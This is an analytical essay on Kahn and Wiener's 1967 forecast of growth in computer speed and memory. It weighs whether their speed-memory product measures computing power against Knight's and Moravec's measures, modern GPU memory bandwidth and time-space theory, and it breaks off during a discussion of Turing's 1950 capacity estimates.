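# Growth in computer speed and memory as a forecast of machine intelligence

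## The 1967 forecast and the terms it used

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony J. Wiener forecast how far computers would develop by the end of the century. They rated a computer by the size of its memory divided by the time it takes to do one addition. They reported that this figure had been growing tenfold every two or three years. Another 33 years of such growth would multiply it by between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁶, and even much slower growth would multiply it by between 10⁵ and 10¹⁰. They inferred that computers could by then match or surpass some "human-like" intellectual abilities.

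The 1967 forecast is an early example of a recurring argument that uses growth in computer capacity as evidence about future machine intelligence. Computer hardware did grow enormously by 2000, but the programs of that year fell well short of general human ability. Whether the forecast was good depends on which part is being judged, and defining its terms first helps separate those parts.

### Speed, add time and memory

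A computer performs basic operations such as fetching numbers, adding or comparing them, and storing the results. Its processing speed is the number of these operations it performs each second. Its add time, the time it takes to do one addition, is a closely related measure. A machine with an add time of five microseconds (five millionths of a second) performs 200,000 additions a second, and halving the add time doubles that number. Kahn and Wiener divided by add time because a shorter add time means a higher speed.

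Memory capacity is the number of bits or bytes a machine can hold ready for its processor. A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a byte is eight bits. Disks and tapes do not count, because the machine has to copy their data into memory before it can work on it.

Suppose, then, a large computer of the mid-1960s with a memory of one million bits and an add time of five microseconds. (These are round numbers for the sake of illustration, not the specification of any particular model.) Kahn and Wiener's measure for this machine is

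1,000,000 bits ÷ 0.000005 seconds = 200,000,000,000, or 2 × 10¹¹, bits per second.

Multiplying the memory by the speed, 1,000,000 × 200,000, gives the same number, so the measure can also be called the speed-memory product. The unit is a little misleading, because nothing in the machine flows at 200 billion bits a second. The figure is only an index for comparing computers. Doubling the memory doubles the index, and so does halving the add time. A slow machine with a large memory can therefore have the same index as a fast machine with a small one, which is one reason to doubt the measure.

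An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a rise of five orders is a factor of 100,000 and would take the example machine from 2 × 10¹¹ to 2 × 10¹⁶. Steady percentage growth produces such increases sooner than most people expect. Malaiya and Sharp, in *Technology Trends*, lecture slides for students of computer architecture, give the general rule that a quantity growing by a factor of (1 + x) each year grows by (1 + x)ⁿ in n years. They ask how long $1,000 takes to become a million dollars if it doubles every year. It takes about ten years, because ten doublings multiply a sum by 1,024, or roughly three orders of magnitude.

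### Kahn, Wiener and the Hudson Institute

Kahn was a physicist and mathematician who made his name with studies of nuclear war during about a dozen years at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that began as an arm of the US Air Force. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, recounts that in 1961 Kahn co-founded the Hudson Institute, which soon employed at least 80 people, and that in the middle of the decade he began to turn from military strategy to long-range forecasting. *The Year 2000* drew together five years of the institute's work on the future. Kahn's biographer, B. Bruce-Briggs, later called it the fundamental text of the field.

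Hudson was a policy research centre. Time magazine's reviewer of the book listed the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense among its clients, and called its work "educated guesswork". Wiener, a sociologist, was on the research staff, and other staff members contributed to the book. The sociologist Daniel Bell wrote the introduction. Bell chaired the Commission on the Year 2000, a group of scholars that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences had convened to think about the coming decades, and Kahn and Wiener prepared the book as part of the commission's working papers.

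Neither the commission nor Kahn claimed that such work was very reliable. In *Public Affairs; Herman Kahn*, a recorded lecture at the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy, Kahn said that the Hudson Institute did these studies on a grant, not under contract to a client. He said that one reason to study the next thirty-three years was to guide policy, but that the institute did not yet do the studies well enough to trust the guidance.

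### What "surprise-free" meant

Kahn and Wiener set out their method in an article for *Toward the Year 2000*, a special issue of the Academy's journal *Daedalus* published in summer 1967, shortly before the book. They first identified long-term trends that seemed likely to continue, such as economic growth, urbanisation and the accumulation of scientific knowledge. They sorted these into thirteen elements of a single "multifold trend", most of which they traced back hundreds of years. They then grouped the major events of the century into thirty-three-year periods to see what had changed from one to the next. Finally, they built baselines, statistical where possible, for quantities such as population, literacy and gross national product (GNP).

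Kahn and Wiener used these materials to make a "surprise-free" projection, which they defined as one "that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility". It resembles what economists call a naive projection, which continues current tendencies, but it also takes into account whatever theory and evidence bear on current expectations. For world population in 2000, a naive projection gave about 7.2 billion, while their surprise-free projection gave 6.4 billion.

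Kahn and Wiener called their projection "surprise-free", but they wrote that it would be very surprising if the next thirty-three years, or any period of that length, passed without surprises. They found in their review of the century that hardly anyone speculating in 1900 or in 1933 would have foreseen most of the large events of the following third of a century. The projection left out war between the major powers, revolution, famine, depression and new mass movements because nobody could say which of these would happen, not because all of them were improbable. Kahn and Wiener thought the long-run probability curve often looks very flat, with no course of events clearly more likely than another, so a forecaster who wants to explore any future in detail has to choose one somewhat arbitrarily. A sceptical reader could still use the projection as a norm to disagree with.

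In the book, they denied that they were trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser notes the denial, but he also finds hundreds of statements in the book that he thinks a reader would most naturally take as predictions. The passage on computers has elements of both. Its figures are conditional, since they follow only if the growth continues, but its conclusion about human-like abilities goes beyond what extrapolating any figure could show.

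### The arithmetic of the projection

The projected factors follow from the growth rates. A quantity that rises tenfold every three years does so eleven times in 33 years, which multiplies it by 10¹¹. A quantity that rises tenfold every two years does so 16.5 times, which multiplies it by about 3 × 10¹⁶, or 10¹⁶ in round figures.

These numbers describe the product of speed and memory, so they are larger than the change in either one. If speed and memory grow equally, each accounts for half of the orders of magnitude. A ten-billion-fold rise in the product, or ten orders of magnitude, then means that a machine becomes 100,000 times as fast and has 100,000 times the memory. Likewise, if the product rises tenfold every two to three years, it doubles about every 7 to 11 months, while speed and memory each double about every 14 to 22 months.

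The table applies the four cases to the example machine, which has one million bits of memory and performs 200,000 additions a second, on the assumption that speed and memory share the growth equally.

| Case | Rise in the product by 2000 | Rise in speed and in memory | Each doubles about every | Memory in 2000 | Additions per second in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth, low end | 10⁵ | 316 times | 48 months | 40 million bytes | 63 million |
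| Slower growth, high end | 10¹⁰ | 100,000 times | 24 months | 12.5 billion bytes | 20 billion |
| Tenfold every three years | 10¹¹ | 316,000 times | 22 months | 40 billion bytes | 63 billion |
| Tenfold every two years | 10¹⁶ | 100 million times | 14 months | 12.5 trillion bytes | 20 trillion |

The forecast ranges from 10⁵ to 10¹⁶, with a gap of only one order of magnitude between the top of the slower case and the bottom of the faster one. The machine in the bottom row has a speed-memory product a hundred billion times that of the machine in the top row. Hardware would be unlikely to fall outside so wide a range, but the forecast still makes a substantive claim, because even the lowest figure requires the product to double about every two years for a third of a century.

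The economic projections in the Daedalus article show how unusual such growth was. Kahn and Wiener expected income per head to grow by between 1 and 10 per cent a year, and called those rates high. At 10 per cent a year, income rises about 23-fold in 33 years. A tenfold rise every three years is growth of about 115 per cent a year, and every two years about 216 per cent. At such rates, a small change in the assumed pace makes a huge difference to the outcome. The difference between "every two years" and "every three years" changes the computer forecast by five orders of magnitude. Kahn and Wiener's upper and lower estimates for the American GNP in 2000 differed by a factor of only about three.

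Kahn and Wiener could trace most elements of their multifold trend back centuries, and Kahn spoke in his lecture of a thousand years. But electronic computers had existed for little more than two decades in 1967, so the projection covered a longer period than the record behind it. Bell had warned the commission about this kind of extrapolation. He said that most forecasting simply extrapolated time series, and that those working on the Futuribles project, a forecasting group in Paris, had come to distrust the method for anything beyond the barest baseline.

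The rate itself was plausible, however. In *Revolution Yet to Happen* (1997), the computer engineers Gordon Bell and Jim Gray put the growth of processor speed and of storage capacity at 60 per cent a year each. At that rate each doubles every eighteen months, near the middle of the forecast's range of 14 to 22 months, and their product rises tenfold about every two and a half years. A rate for one period does not establish the whole path from 1967, but it suggests that Kahn and Wiener had not mistaken a brief spurt for a lasting trend.

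### Computers in the list of likely innovations

The Daedalus article lists one hundred areas in which, Kahn and Wiener wrote, technological innovation "will almost certainly occur" by 2000. Many entries, such as human hibernation for short periods (number 19), have nothing to do with computing. Most of the computing entries are about computers becoming common. Businesses would use them everywhere to store and process information, homes and firms would share time on large machines and pay for metered use, and a home computer would "run" the household and communicate with the outside world. The article gives no figures for computer speed, memory or their growth.

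Entry 76 comes closest to machine intelligence. In it, Kahn and Wiener predicted the widespread use of computers for "intellectual and professional assistance", such as translation, teaching, literary research, medical diagnosis, traffic control, crime detection, computation, design and analysis. They ended the list with the use of computers, "to some degree", as "a general intellectual collaborator".

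This is a more modest claim than the one in the book, because a collaborator only has to supply what its partner lacks. A machine that searches a library or checks the stresses in a bridge may greatly help a scholar or an engineer without matching them at anything they would call thinking. To match or surpass people at a human-like ability, a machine has to perform it at least as well as they do. Entry 76 also does not depend on the speed-memory product, since better programs on machines only somewhat larger than those of 1967 might have been enough to make it true.

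Kahn and Wiener seem to have been very confident of the list as a whole. It reappears in the book under the heading of innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". There they wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion that it was highly likely to arrive before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. This could mean only that they thought most of the items had a good chance. Muehlhauser argues for a stricter reading, based on a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, for which Kahn and Wiener offered "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. If the items on the second list really were less likely, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of the hundred a probability above 83 per cent.

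That level of confidence was too high for the list in general, though much less so for its computer entries. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that expert judges counted fewer than half of the hundred forecasts as good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those in computers and communication. That success doesn't support the claim about human-like abilities, because the judges were assessing entries such as "pervasive business use of computers", which concern what people would do with the machines and don't compare the machine's mind to theirs.

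### The measure, the trend and the inference

Kahn and Wiener's passage on computers makes three claims, and a reader can accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

The claim behind the measure is that a computer's memory divided by its add time roughly indicates how capable it is. One could have tested this in 1967, without relying on any forecast, by checking whether machines with higher scores got correspondingly more work done.

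The trend is the claim that the measure will keep rising, by between five and sixteen orders of magnitude before 2000. One can test it by looking up the memory and speed of the machines built by then. The surprise-free method properly applies to this part of the argument, since it concerns a variable with a past record and a growth rate. The claim could turn out true even if the measure were a poor one, just as a forecast of the average weight of cars could be exact and reveal little about how well they drive.

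The inference is the claim that machines with so much more capacity could match or surpass people in some human-like abilities. The surprise-free method cannot support this claim, because Kahn and Wiener had no series of past values for such abilities, in machines or in people, to extend to 2000. The step from capacity to ability therefore needs a separate argument. If the trend had held exactly, but the computers of 2000 had only done payroll a hundred billion times faster, the measure and the trend would have been sound and the inference would have failed. If hardware had instead stopped improving in 1975, and somebody had then written an intelligent program for the machines of that year, the conclusion about human-like abilities would have come true, but growth in capacity would have had little to do with it.

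The wording of the conclusion makes it even harder to test. "Some" human-like abilities could mean two or a great many, and Kahn and Wiener set no task or standard of performance. Computers of the 1960s were already far better than people at arithmetic, which had once seemed a mark of a good mind. *Computers aren't so smart, after all* (1974), a magazine article by a chess player, reports that a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won a number of games in local tournaments in the late 1960s. The player soon learned to beat it every time by keeping the position quiet. The claim needed hardly any further growth in hardware if playing chess as well as an average club member counts as matching a human-like ability. But it is not obvious how many orders of magnitude of growth would be enough for understanding a conversation or framing a new scientific problem, or whether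 any number would.

The same article suggests that this step seemed natural to so many people at the time mainly because of how we judge one another. We say that a person has "brains" when he absorbs facts quickly, remembers them, does hard sums in his head and is never caught in a mistake. Admirers of Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, used to praise his mind as almost computerlike. A machine with a large memory and a short add time displays these same qualities, so it was easy to suppose that the rest of intelligence would follow. On the popular view, as the article describes it, a machine's potential lay in its hardware, and a program was like a recipe given to someone who already knew how to cook. This is one writer's guess about public attitudes, and it does not show that Kahn and Wiener reasoned the same way. But it does identify the assumption their inference depends on, that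 gains in the memory and speed they measured would bring the other qualities of intelligence with them.

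## Whether speed multiplied by memory measures computing power

Kahn and Wiener's measure gives speed and memory equal weight for every machine and task. One way to judge whether equal weighting makes sense is to ask what more speed or more memory lets a machine do that it could not do before.

### The case for the product

A computer needs both speed and memory. A fast machine with little memory can handle only small programs and small sets of data. A slow machine with a large memory can hold a big problem but may take weeks to work through it. Measuring only speed would overrate the first machine, and measuring only memory would overrate the second. Multiplying speed by memory gives both machines a lower rating, because the product is low whenever either factor is very low.

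The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, uses early Macintosh computers to illustrate the need to balance speed and memory. The first model, released in 1984, executed half a million instructions a second and had an eighth of a megabyte of memory (a megabyte is a million bytes). People thought it was very fast, but it could run only small programs. A model with the same speed and half a megabyte ran larger programs tolerably fast, and one with a full megabyte seemed almost slow. The last model in the line had the same speed and four megabytes. Users found it intolerably slow, and machines with processors ten times as fast soon replaced it.

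Moravec thinks buyers kept speed and memory in balance by asking which of the two to spend the next dollar on. By his figures, the balance goes back to the first electronic computers, which had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations a second. Medium-sized computers had a million of each in 1980, supercomputers had a billion of each in 1990, and the largest machines of the late 1990s could have a trillion of each.

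Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframe computers at IBM, had turned the same ratio into a rule of thumb that a balanced machine has one byte of memory for each instruction per second, or one megabyte for each MIPS (million instructions per second). *Petascale Computational Systems* (Bell, Gray and Szalay, 2005) lists it among several of Amdahl's rules that still held approximately after forty years, though the ratio of memory to speed had risen. The example machine of the mid-1960s fits the rule fairly well, with 125,000 bytes for 200,000 additions per second, or about 0.6 bytes for each.

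If every machine kept to this ratio, speed, memory and their product would all rank computers in the same order, and Kahn and Wiener could safely have used any of the three. But the historical record gives little support for multiplying speed by memory, because when two quantities rise together, past data can't show whether their product tracks useful work better than either alone.

### How much more a balanced machine can do

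When speed and memory grow by the same factor, their product grows by the square of that factor. The ten-billion-fold rise at the top of Kahn and Wiener's slower case therefore means a machine only 100,000 times as fast, with 100,000 times the memory. That machine can do the old machine's jobs 100,000 times as quickly, or it can process 100,000 times as much data, enough to fill its larger memory, in the time the old machine needed to go through its own full memory. The ten-billion figure comes from multiplying these two gains, but the machine cannot deliver both at once.

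For many jobs the gain is smaller still. Bell and his co-authors point out that when a program compares every item in a collection with every other, the work grows with the square of the number of items, so a thousand times as much data can mean a million times as much work. The new machine could hold 100,000 times as many items as the old one, but it would take 100,000 times as long to compare them all. In the time the old machine needed for its full collection, the new one could handle a collection only about 316 times as large, and most of the added memory would go unused.

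Kahn and Wiener's measure can fairly be defended as only an index, which needs to rank machines in the right order but not to show the distances between them. That defence weakens the use they made of it, however. A forecast that computers will improve ten-billion-fold makes human-like abilities sound much closer than a forecast that speed and memory will each increase 100,000-fold, although both describe the same machine.

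### Running slowly and not running at all

A machine with half the speed takes twice as long to run a program but reaches the same answer, whereas a machine with too little memory often cannot run the program at all. If a program and its data need 200,000 bytes at once, a machine with 150,000 cannot run it as written, however fast it is. Programmers of the 1960s often got round this by splitting a program into parts and loading each part from tape or disk when it was needed. The program could then run in less memory, but splitting it took skill, and loading the parts could add a long wait.

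How sluggish a computer feels when its memory is full depends on the ratio of memory to speed. This ratio, which Moravec calls the time constant, is roughly the time the computer takes to run once through everything in its memory. A computer with one megabyte per MIPS has a time constant of one second. The table lists the time constant and the product of speed and memory for his Macintosh models.

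| Model | Memory (megabytes) | Speed (MIPS) | Product (first model = 1) | Time to run once through memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Macintosh | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 seconds |
| "Fat Mac" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 second |
| Mac Plus | 1 | 1/2 | 8 | 2 seconds |
| Mac Classic | 4 | 1/2 | 32 | 8 seconds |

Multiplying speed by memory puts the Mac Classic 32 times above the original Mac, yet people remembered the original as fast and the Classic as unbearably slow. Their complaint was partly about the larger programs they had come to run, and the Classic could presumably have run the programs of 1984 as quickly as the original did. It is therefore correct to rank the Classic higher, but the figure of 32 doesn't match anything a user would have noticed.

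Some machines depart from Amdahl's ratio on purpose. Moravec mentions audio and video processors, which have many MIPS for each megabyte, and time-lapse security cameras, which store many megabytes for each MIPS. Multiplying speed by memory might well give the same result for a video processor and a security camera, though neither could do the other's work. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) charts computers and living things with MIPS and megabytes on separate axes. He also shows that speed itself may not be a single number. He puts the chess chips of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played at world-champion level in 1997, at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, but the general-purpose part of the same machine at only 1,000 MIPS.

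Prices are another reason to doubt the equal weighting. *The Five-Minute Rule Ten Years Later*, a paper on the economics of computer storage, cites an earlier estimate that one instruction per second of processing power cost as much as ten bytes of memory. A decade later the figure was one byte on personal computers, still ten on minicomputers, and about a thousand on mainframes, whose processors the paper describes as overpriced. Whatever the prices, a buyer who wanted the highest product of speed and memory for a fixed sum would spend half on processing power and half on memory. At mainframe prices, that would buy about a thousand bytes for each instruction per second, whereas Amdahl recommended one. Either Amdahl's advice was very poor, or sensible buyers do not try to maximise the product.

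### Knight's formula

A more careful measure already existed when Kahn and Wiener wrote. In 1966 Kenneth Knight, an assistant professor at Stanford's business school, published ratings of 225 computers that had appeared between 1944 and 1963. His formula for computing power, in operations per second, was

P = 10¹² × Mⁱ ÷ (c + w).

Here c is the time in microseconds that the central processor takes to do a million operations, and w is the time it stands idle during those operations while it waits for data to come in or go out. Dividing a million operations by a time in microseconds gives a rate per second once the result is multiplied by another million, which accounts for the 10¹². M is the size of the memory relative to a reference machine with 32,000 words of 36 bits:

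M = (L − 7) × T × F ÷ (32,000 × 29),

where L is the length of a word in bits, T is the number of words, and F is a factor of 2 for machines whose words can vary in length and 1 for the rest. The exponent i is 1/2 for scientific work and 1/3 for commercial work.

To find c, Knight weighted each type of instruction by how often it occurred in scientific and commercial programs, rather than relying on add time. He examined about 15 million operations from more than a hundred scientific problems run on two IBM machines, and over a million operations from nine commercial programs such as payroll and stock control. Branches, shifts, logical tests and the loading of registers together had the largest weight, at 72 per cent for scientific programs and 74 per cent for commercial ones. Addition took up little of the computers' time, but add time was probably still a fair proxy, since a machine that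 adds quickly tends to do these other things quickly too.

The exponents have a weaker basis. Knight found no practical way to measure what memory contributes, so he asked 43 engineers, programmers and other experienced people. Their opinions varied, but he judged them close enough to use in the formula. Doubling a machine's memory raises its rating by 41 per cent with the scientific exponent and by 26 per cent with the commercial one. Doubling its speed doubles the rating in both cases, if input and output keep pace.

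Kahn and Wiener would give two computers the same score if one were four times as fast as the other but had a quarter of the memory. Knight's formula rates the faster machine twice as high for scientific work and about two and a half times as high for commercial work. The true exponents may differ from his, and they surely vary from one program to another. But the people he consulted, who worked with these machines, did not think doubling the memory was worth as much as doubling the speed.

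### Moravec's information measure

Ten years later Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, looked for a measure that would apply to any device at all, because he wanted to compare computers with nervous systems. He started from the observation that a thing which computes a great deal changes in complicated and unexpected ways, while a rock, which stays as it is, computes very little. Information theory provides a unit for this. To pick out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂(N) bits, that is, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to narrow N down to one. If a machine can go from its present state to any of N next states, and the step takes t seconds, Moravec defines its "compute power" as

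log₂(N) ÷ t bits per second.

When the next states are not equally likely, or take different times to reach, the measure is the sum of −p log₂(p) ÷ t over those states, where p is a state's probability and t is the time to reach it. It is zero for a completely predictable machine.

Moravec applied the measure to the PDP-10, a computer that many artificial intelligence laboratories used. In about one microsecond it could execute one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ accumulators (places that hold the number the processor is working on) and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. Most of these combinations led to different next states, so the number of possibilities is 2⁵ × 2⁴ × 2¹⁸ = 2²⁷, and the compute power is 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second.

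He called this an extreme upper bound, because many different sequences of instructions end in the same state, often because the order of the instructions makes no difference. If order never mattered, the number of distinct results after one second, or a million instructions, would be smaller by a factor of 1,000,000! (the number of ways to arrange a million things in order). The logarithm of that number is about 18.5 million bits, which reduces the figure from 27 million to 8.5 million bits per second.

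Doubling the PDP-10's memory would double Kahn and Wiener's index. In Moravec's calculation, it would increase the number of locations from 2¹⁸ to 2¹⁹, raising the upper bound from 27 bits per microsecond to 28, or by about 4 per cent. Even relative to the lower figure, the extra bit is a gain of only about 12 per cent. The gain is small because each instruction deals with one location at a time. Doubling the number of locations adds one more yes-or-no choice about which location to use, but the machine still changes only one.

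The table shows how much the measures differ if input and output get faster along with the processor. For Moravec's measure, it uses the upper bound for the PDP-10.

| Change to the machine | Speed-memory product | Knight, scientific | Knight, commercial | Moravec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory doubles | 2 times | 1.41 times | 1.26 times | 1.04 times |
| Speed doubles | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
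| Both double | 4 times | 2.8 times | 2.5 times | 2.1 times |
| Both grow 100,000 times | 10 billion times | 32 million times | 4.6 million times | 160,000 times |

Every column in the last row describes the same machine. Another reasonable measure would have given a rise about 60,000 times smaller than the ten-billion-fold figure.

Moravec rated memory separately from speed, rather than multiplying the two as Kahn and Wiener did. He called the total number of bits a machine can hold its "compute energy" and compared the two ratings to a battery's power and stored energy. Dividing memory by speed gives a meaningful quantity, a time in seconds. For the PDP-10, which had about 9.4 million bits of memory and a speed rating of 8.5 million bits per second, the result is 1.1 seconds. This is how long the machine could run at full effectiveness before it reached a state that it could have reached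 sooner by another route.

The measure also has a serious weakness, because it is based on how varied a machine's behavior can be, not how useful. A circuit that produced random noise would score very well. Moravec accepted that how much computing a device does depends on who is watching. He gave the example of a display that flashes 1, 2, 3, 4, which an adult finds predictable but a young child might find informative. The measure is also a poor guide to how a machine handles programs that do not fit in its memory.

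Later work on the same lines gives memory even less weight. In *Using Information Theory to Study the Efficiency and Capacity of Computers*, Ryabko (2010) defines a computer's capacity as the value that log₂ N(T) ÷ T approaches as T grows, where N(T) is the number of different sequences of instructions whose total running time is T. He applied this definition to two model computers that Donald Knuth had specified for his textbooks. MIX, which resembles machines of the 1970s, had a capacity of about 28 bits per unit of its own time, and the more modern MMIX had between 31 and 32. In both cases the quickest instructions accounted for nearly all of the capacity.

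Ryabko also considered a designer who can buy, for the same price, either a faster memory or one sixteen times as large. One access takes 1.2 clock cycles in the first and 1.4 in the second. The speed-memory product is sixteen times higher with the large memory, because add time does not change. Ryabko's capacity is higher with the small, fast memory, but only minutely, because instructions that use memory contribute almost nothing to the total in either design. A measure so insensitive to memory would hardly differ between a machine that can hold a program and one that can't, so the product is the better measure in this respect.

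### Memory bandwidth, and the H100 and H200

Neither speed nor memory size measures memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that can move between memory and processor. In the 1960s, add time partly reflected bandwidth, because a typical addition included fetching a number from memory. Processors have since become so much faster than memory that processor speed and memory bandwidth need to be measured separately.

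Nvidia's H100 processor for artificial intelligence and its successor, the H200, make a convenient test because they differ mainly in memory. By Nvidia's specifications, the H100 has 80 billion bytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second, while the H200 has 141 billion bytes and 4.8 trillion bytes per second. Both have a peak arithmetic speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part). The product of speed and memory is therefore 141 ÷ 80, or 1.76, times as large for the H200.

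How much the larger memory helps depends on the work. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in the ordinary design the processor has to read all the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) from memory for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each fits on either processor. Reading those 70 billion bytes takes about 21 milliseconds on the H100 and 15 on the H200, while the arithmetic, at roughly two operations per parameter, would take only about 0.14 milliseconds on either. For a single user, the H100 can therefore produce at most 48 tokens a second and the H200 at most 69, or about 1.4 times as many, which is the ratio of their memory bandwidths.

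Other tasks use each byte many times. The H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A program that does many more operations than that per byte, as large matrix multiplications can, keeps the arithmetic units busy on both processors, so it will run hardly any faster on the H200.

The product can also understate the gain. A model whose parameters occupy 110 billion bytes fits on one H200 but not on one H100. A company that serves many users at once also has to keep some data in memory for each conversation. With the 70-billion-byte model loaded, the H100 has 10 billion bytes left for this and the H200 has 71 billion, so each pass through the parameters can serve about seven times as many conversations on the H200. If only bandwidth limited the work, the total output of text would rise nearly sixfold. Depending on the task, the H200 can be hardly better than the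 H100, 1.4 times as good, almost six times as good, or able to run a program that one H100 cannot, but the product gives 1.76 in every case.

The two processors also break Amdahl's rule. Bell and colleagues calculated that a balanced machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need a thousand trillion bytes of memory. The H100 comes close to that speed with less than a ten-thousandth of that memory. The comparison is rough, because one instruction in Amdahl's sense may do more or less than one FLOP, but no plausible adjustment closes the gap. The H100 reaches its speed by doing hundreds of thousands of operations at once. Its clock ticks fewer than two billion times a second, so a single addition takes at least half a billionth of a second. Kahn and Wiener divided memory by add time, which gives the same result as multiplying memory by speed only for a machine that does one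 addition at a time.

Well before this, according to *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* (2023), scientists who use supercomputers were repeatedly alarmed that each new generation had less memory per core (a core is one of the separate processors on a chip). The number of cores was growing quickly while the performance of each stagnated. Much of the demand for memory seems to have come from old and somewhat wasteful program designs, and the paper argues that the right balance between memory size, bandwidth and arithmetic depends on the application.

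Memory bandwidth has lagged even further behind arithmetic. In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Amir Gholami and colleagues found that over twenty years the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware rose about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth rose only 1.6-fold. Over the whole period, arithmetic speed grew about 60,000-fold and bandwidth about 100-fold. Speed multiplied by memory size would have risen enormously over those years, even for programs that spent most of their time waiting for data.

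### Exchanging time for memory in theory

Multiplying speed by memory implies that halving a machine's memory and doubling its speed leaves it exactly as capable as before. This is correct for some problems. Suppose a computer has to print a long list in sorted order, but it can only read the list, not rewrite it, and its memory holds only a small part of it. It can read through the whole list, keep the smallest items that fit, print them, and then repeat the process for the next smallest. With n items on the list and room for m of them in memory, it makes n ÷ m passes over n items, or n² ÷ m steps. At s steps a second, and leaving aside the work of keeping the chosen items in order, this takes n² ÷ (m × s) seconds. The time therefore depends on memory and speed only through their product, as Kahn and Wiener's measure implies.

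However, the result depends on the restrictions. Once the whole list fits in memory, more memory doesn't help. *The Five-Minute Rule Ten Years Later* describes a better method for a machine that can also write to a disk. The machine sorts as much of the list as memory will hold, writes out each sorted portion, and merges the portions in a second pass. As long as two passes are enough, doubling the memory saves very little time.

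In general, theory sets only loose limits on how far speed and memory can be traded for each other. A program that runs for t steps and uses one memory cell at each step can use at most t cells, so any memory beyond that is wasted. Memory limits running time much more weakly. A memory of m bits has 2^m possible states, so a program that works from it alone must stop within 2^m steps or loop forever. But 300 bits have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so in practice a small memory doesn't stop a computation from running for a very long time.

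In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed that about t ÷ log t cells of memory are always enough for a computation of t steps on a standard theoretical machine that keeps its data on several tapes. Nobody improved much on this until Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proved, in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025), that about √(t log t) cells are enough. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the older bound is about 25 billion cells and the new one about 6 million.

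The machine needs less memory because it recomputes intermediate results whenever they are needed instead of storing them. This can make the running time impractically long, so Williams's theorem does not provide a practical way to run large programs on small computers. It does show that, in principle, extra time can replace a surprising amount of memory. But the trade is far from one for one, and a machine with a thousandth of the memory might need vastly more than a thousand times the speed to make up for it.

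### What the product can and cannot rank

When one computer has both more speed and more memory than another, the product ranks it higher, and so do Knight's formula and Moravec's measure. Kahn and Wiener mainly needed to compare a large machine of 1967 with a large machine of 2000, and this case covers that comparison, since nobody expected speed or memory to fall. If one machine is faster and the other has more memory, the product still ranks them, but a different weighting of speed and memory could reverse the order, and the right weighting depends on the program.

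Machines with the same product of speed and memory can also differ greatly. The product for the example machine of the mid-1960s could grow ten-billion-fold in several ways. If the whole increase goes into memory, and the machine reads one 36-bit word in the time it takes to do one addition, it needs about 44 years to read through its memory once. If the whole increase goes into speed, the machine does two thousand trillion additions a second but still has only 125,000 bytes, room for perhaps 20,000 words of English text. If speed and memory each grow 100,000-fold, it reads through its 12.5 billion bytes in about a seventh of a second, the same time the original machine needed to read its own memory. Kahn and Wiener's forecast describes the third machine only if Amdahl's ratio holds until 2000, which is a separate prediction about what designers would build and buyers would pay for.

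## Why more capacity was not expected to bring intelligence, 1950 to 1975

Most arguments against inferring intelligence from capacity are older than Kahn and Wiener's book, and they apply however one weights speed against memory. A few of their proponents doubted that digital computers could ever think as people do. Many others expected intelligent machines within a few decades, but thought these would depend more on better programs than on bigger computers.

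### Turing's estimates

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of general-purpose computers in the 1930s, was among the first to estimate how much capacity an intelligent machine would need. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing 1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

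Alan Turing started from estimates that the brain stores between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the low end, and thought that most of this capacity held visual impressions and very little was used for the higher kinds of thinking. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits. The Manchester computer he worked on held about 165,000 bits, but he considered 10⁷ practicable with the techniques of 1950. He thought more speed was probably unnecessary, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells do.

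Turing thought the remaining problem was mainly one of programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that sixty people working steadily at that rate might finish the job in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. That comes to about 1.1 billion digits, roughly enough to fill the 10⁹ bits of memory. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind, which people would then teach. He had already taught a simple machine of this kind a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox to count the experiment as a success.

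By these estimates, Kahn and Wiener were forecasting plenty of hardware, which would leave almost everything dependent on the program. The example machine of the mid-1960s, with one million bits, needed a thousand times as much memory and no more speed, so the speed-memory product had to rise by only three orders of magnitude. If speed and memory share the growth equally, the lowest case in the forecast gives the machine of 2000 about a third of the memory Turing asked for, and the next lowest gives it a hundred times what he asked for.

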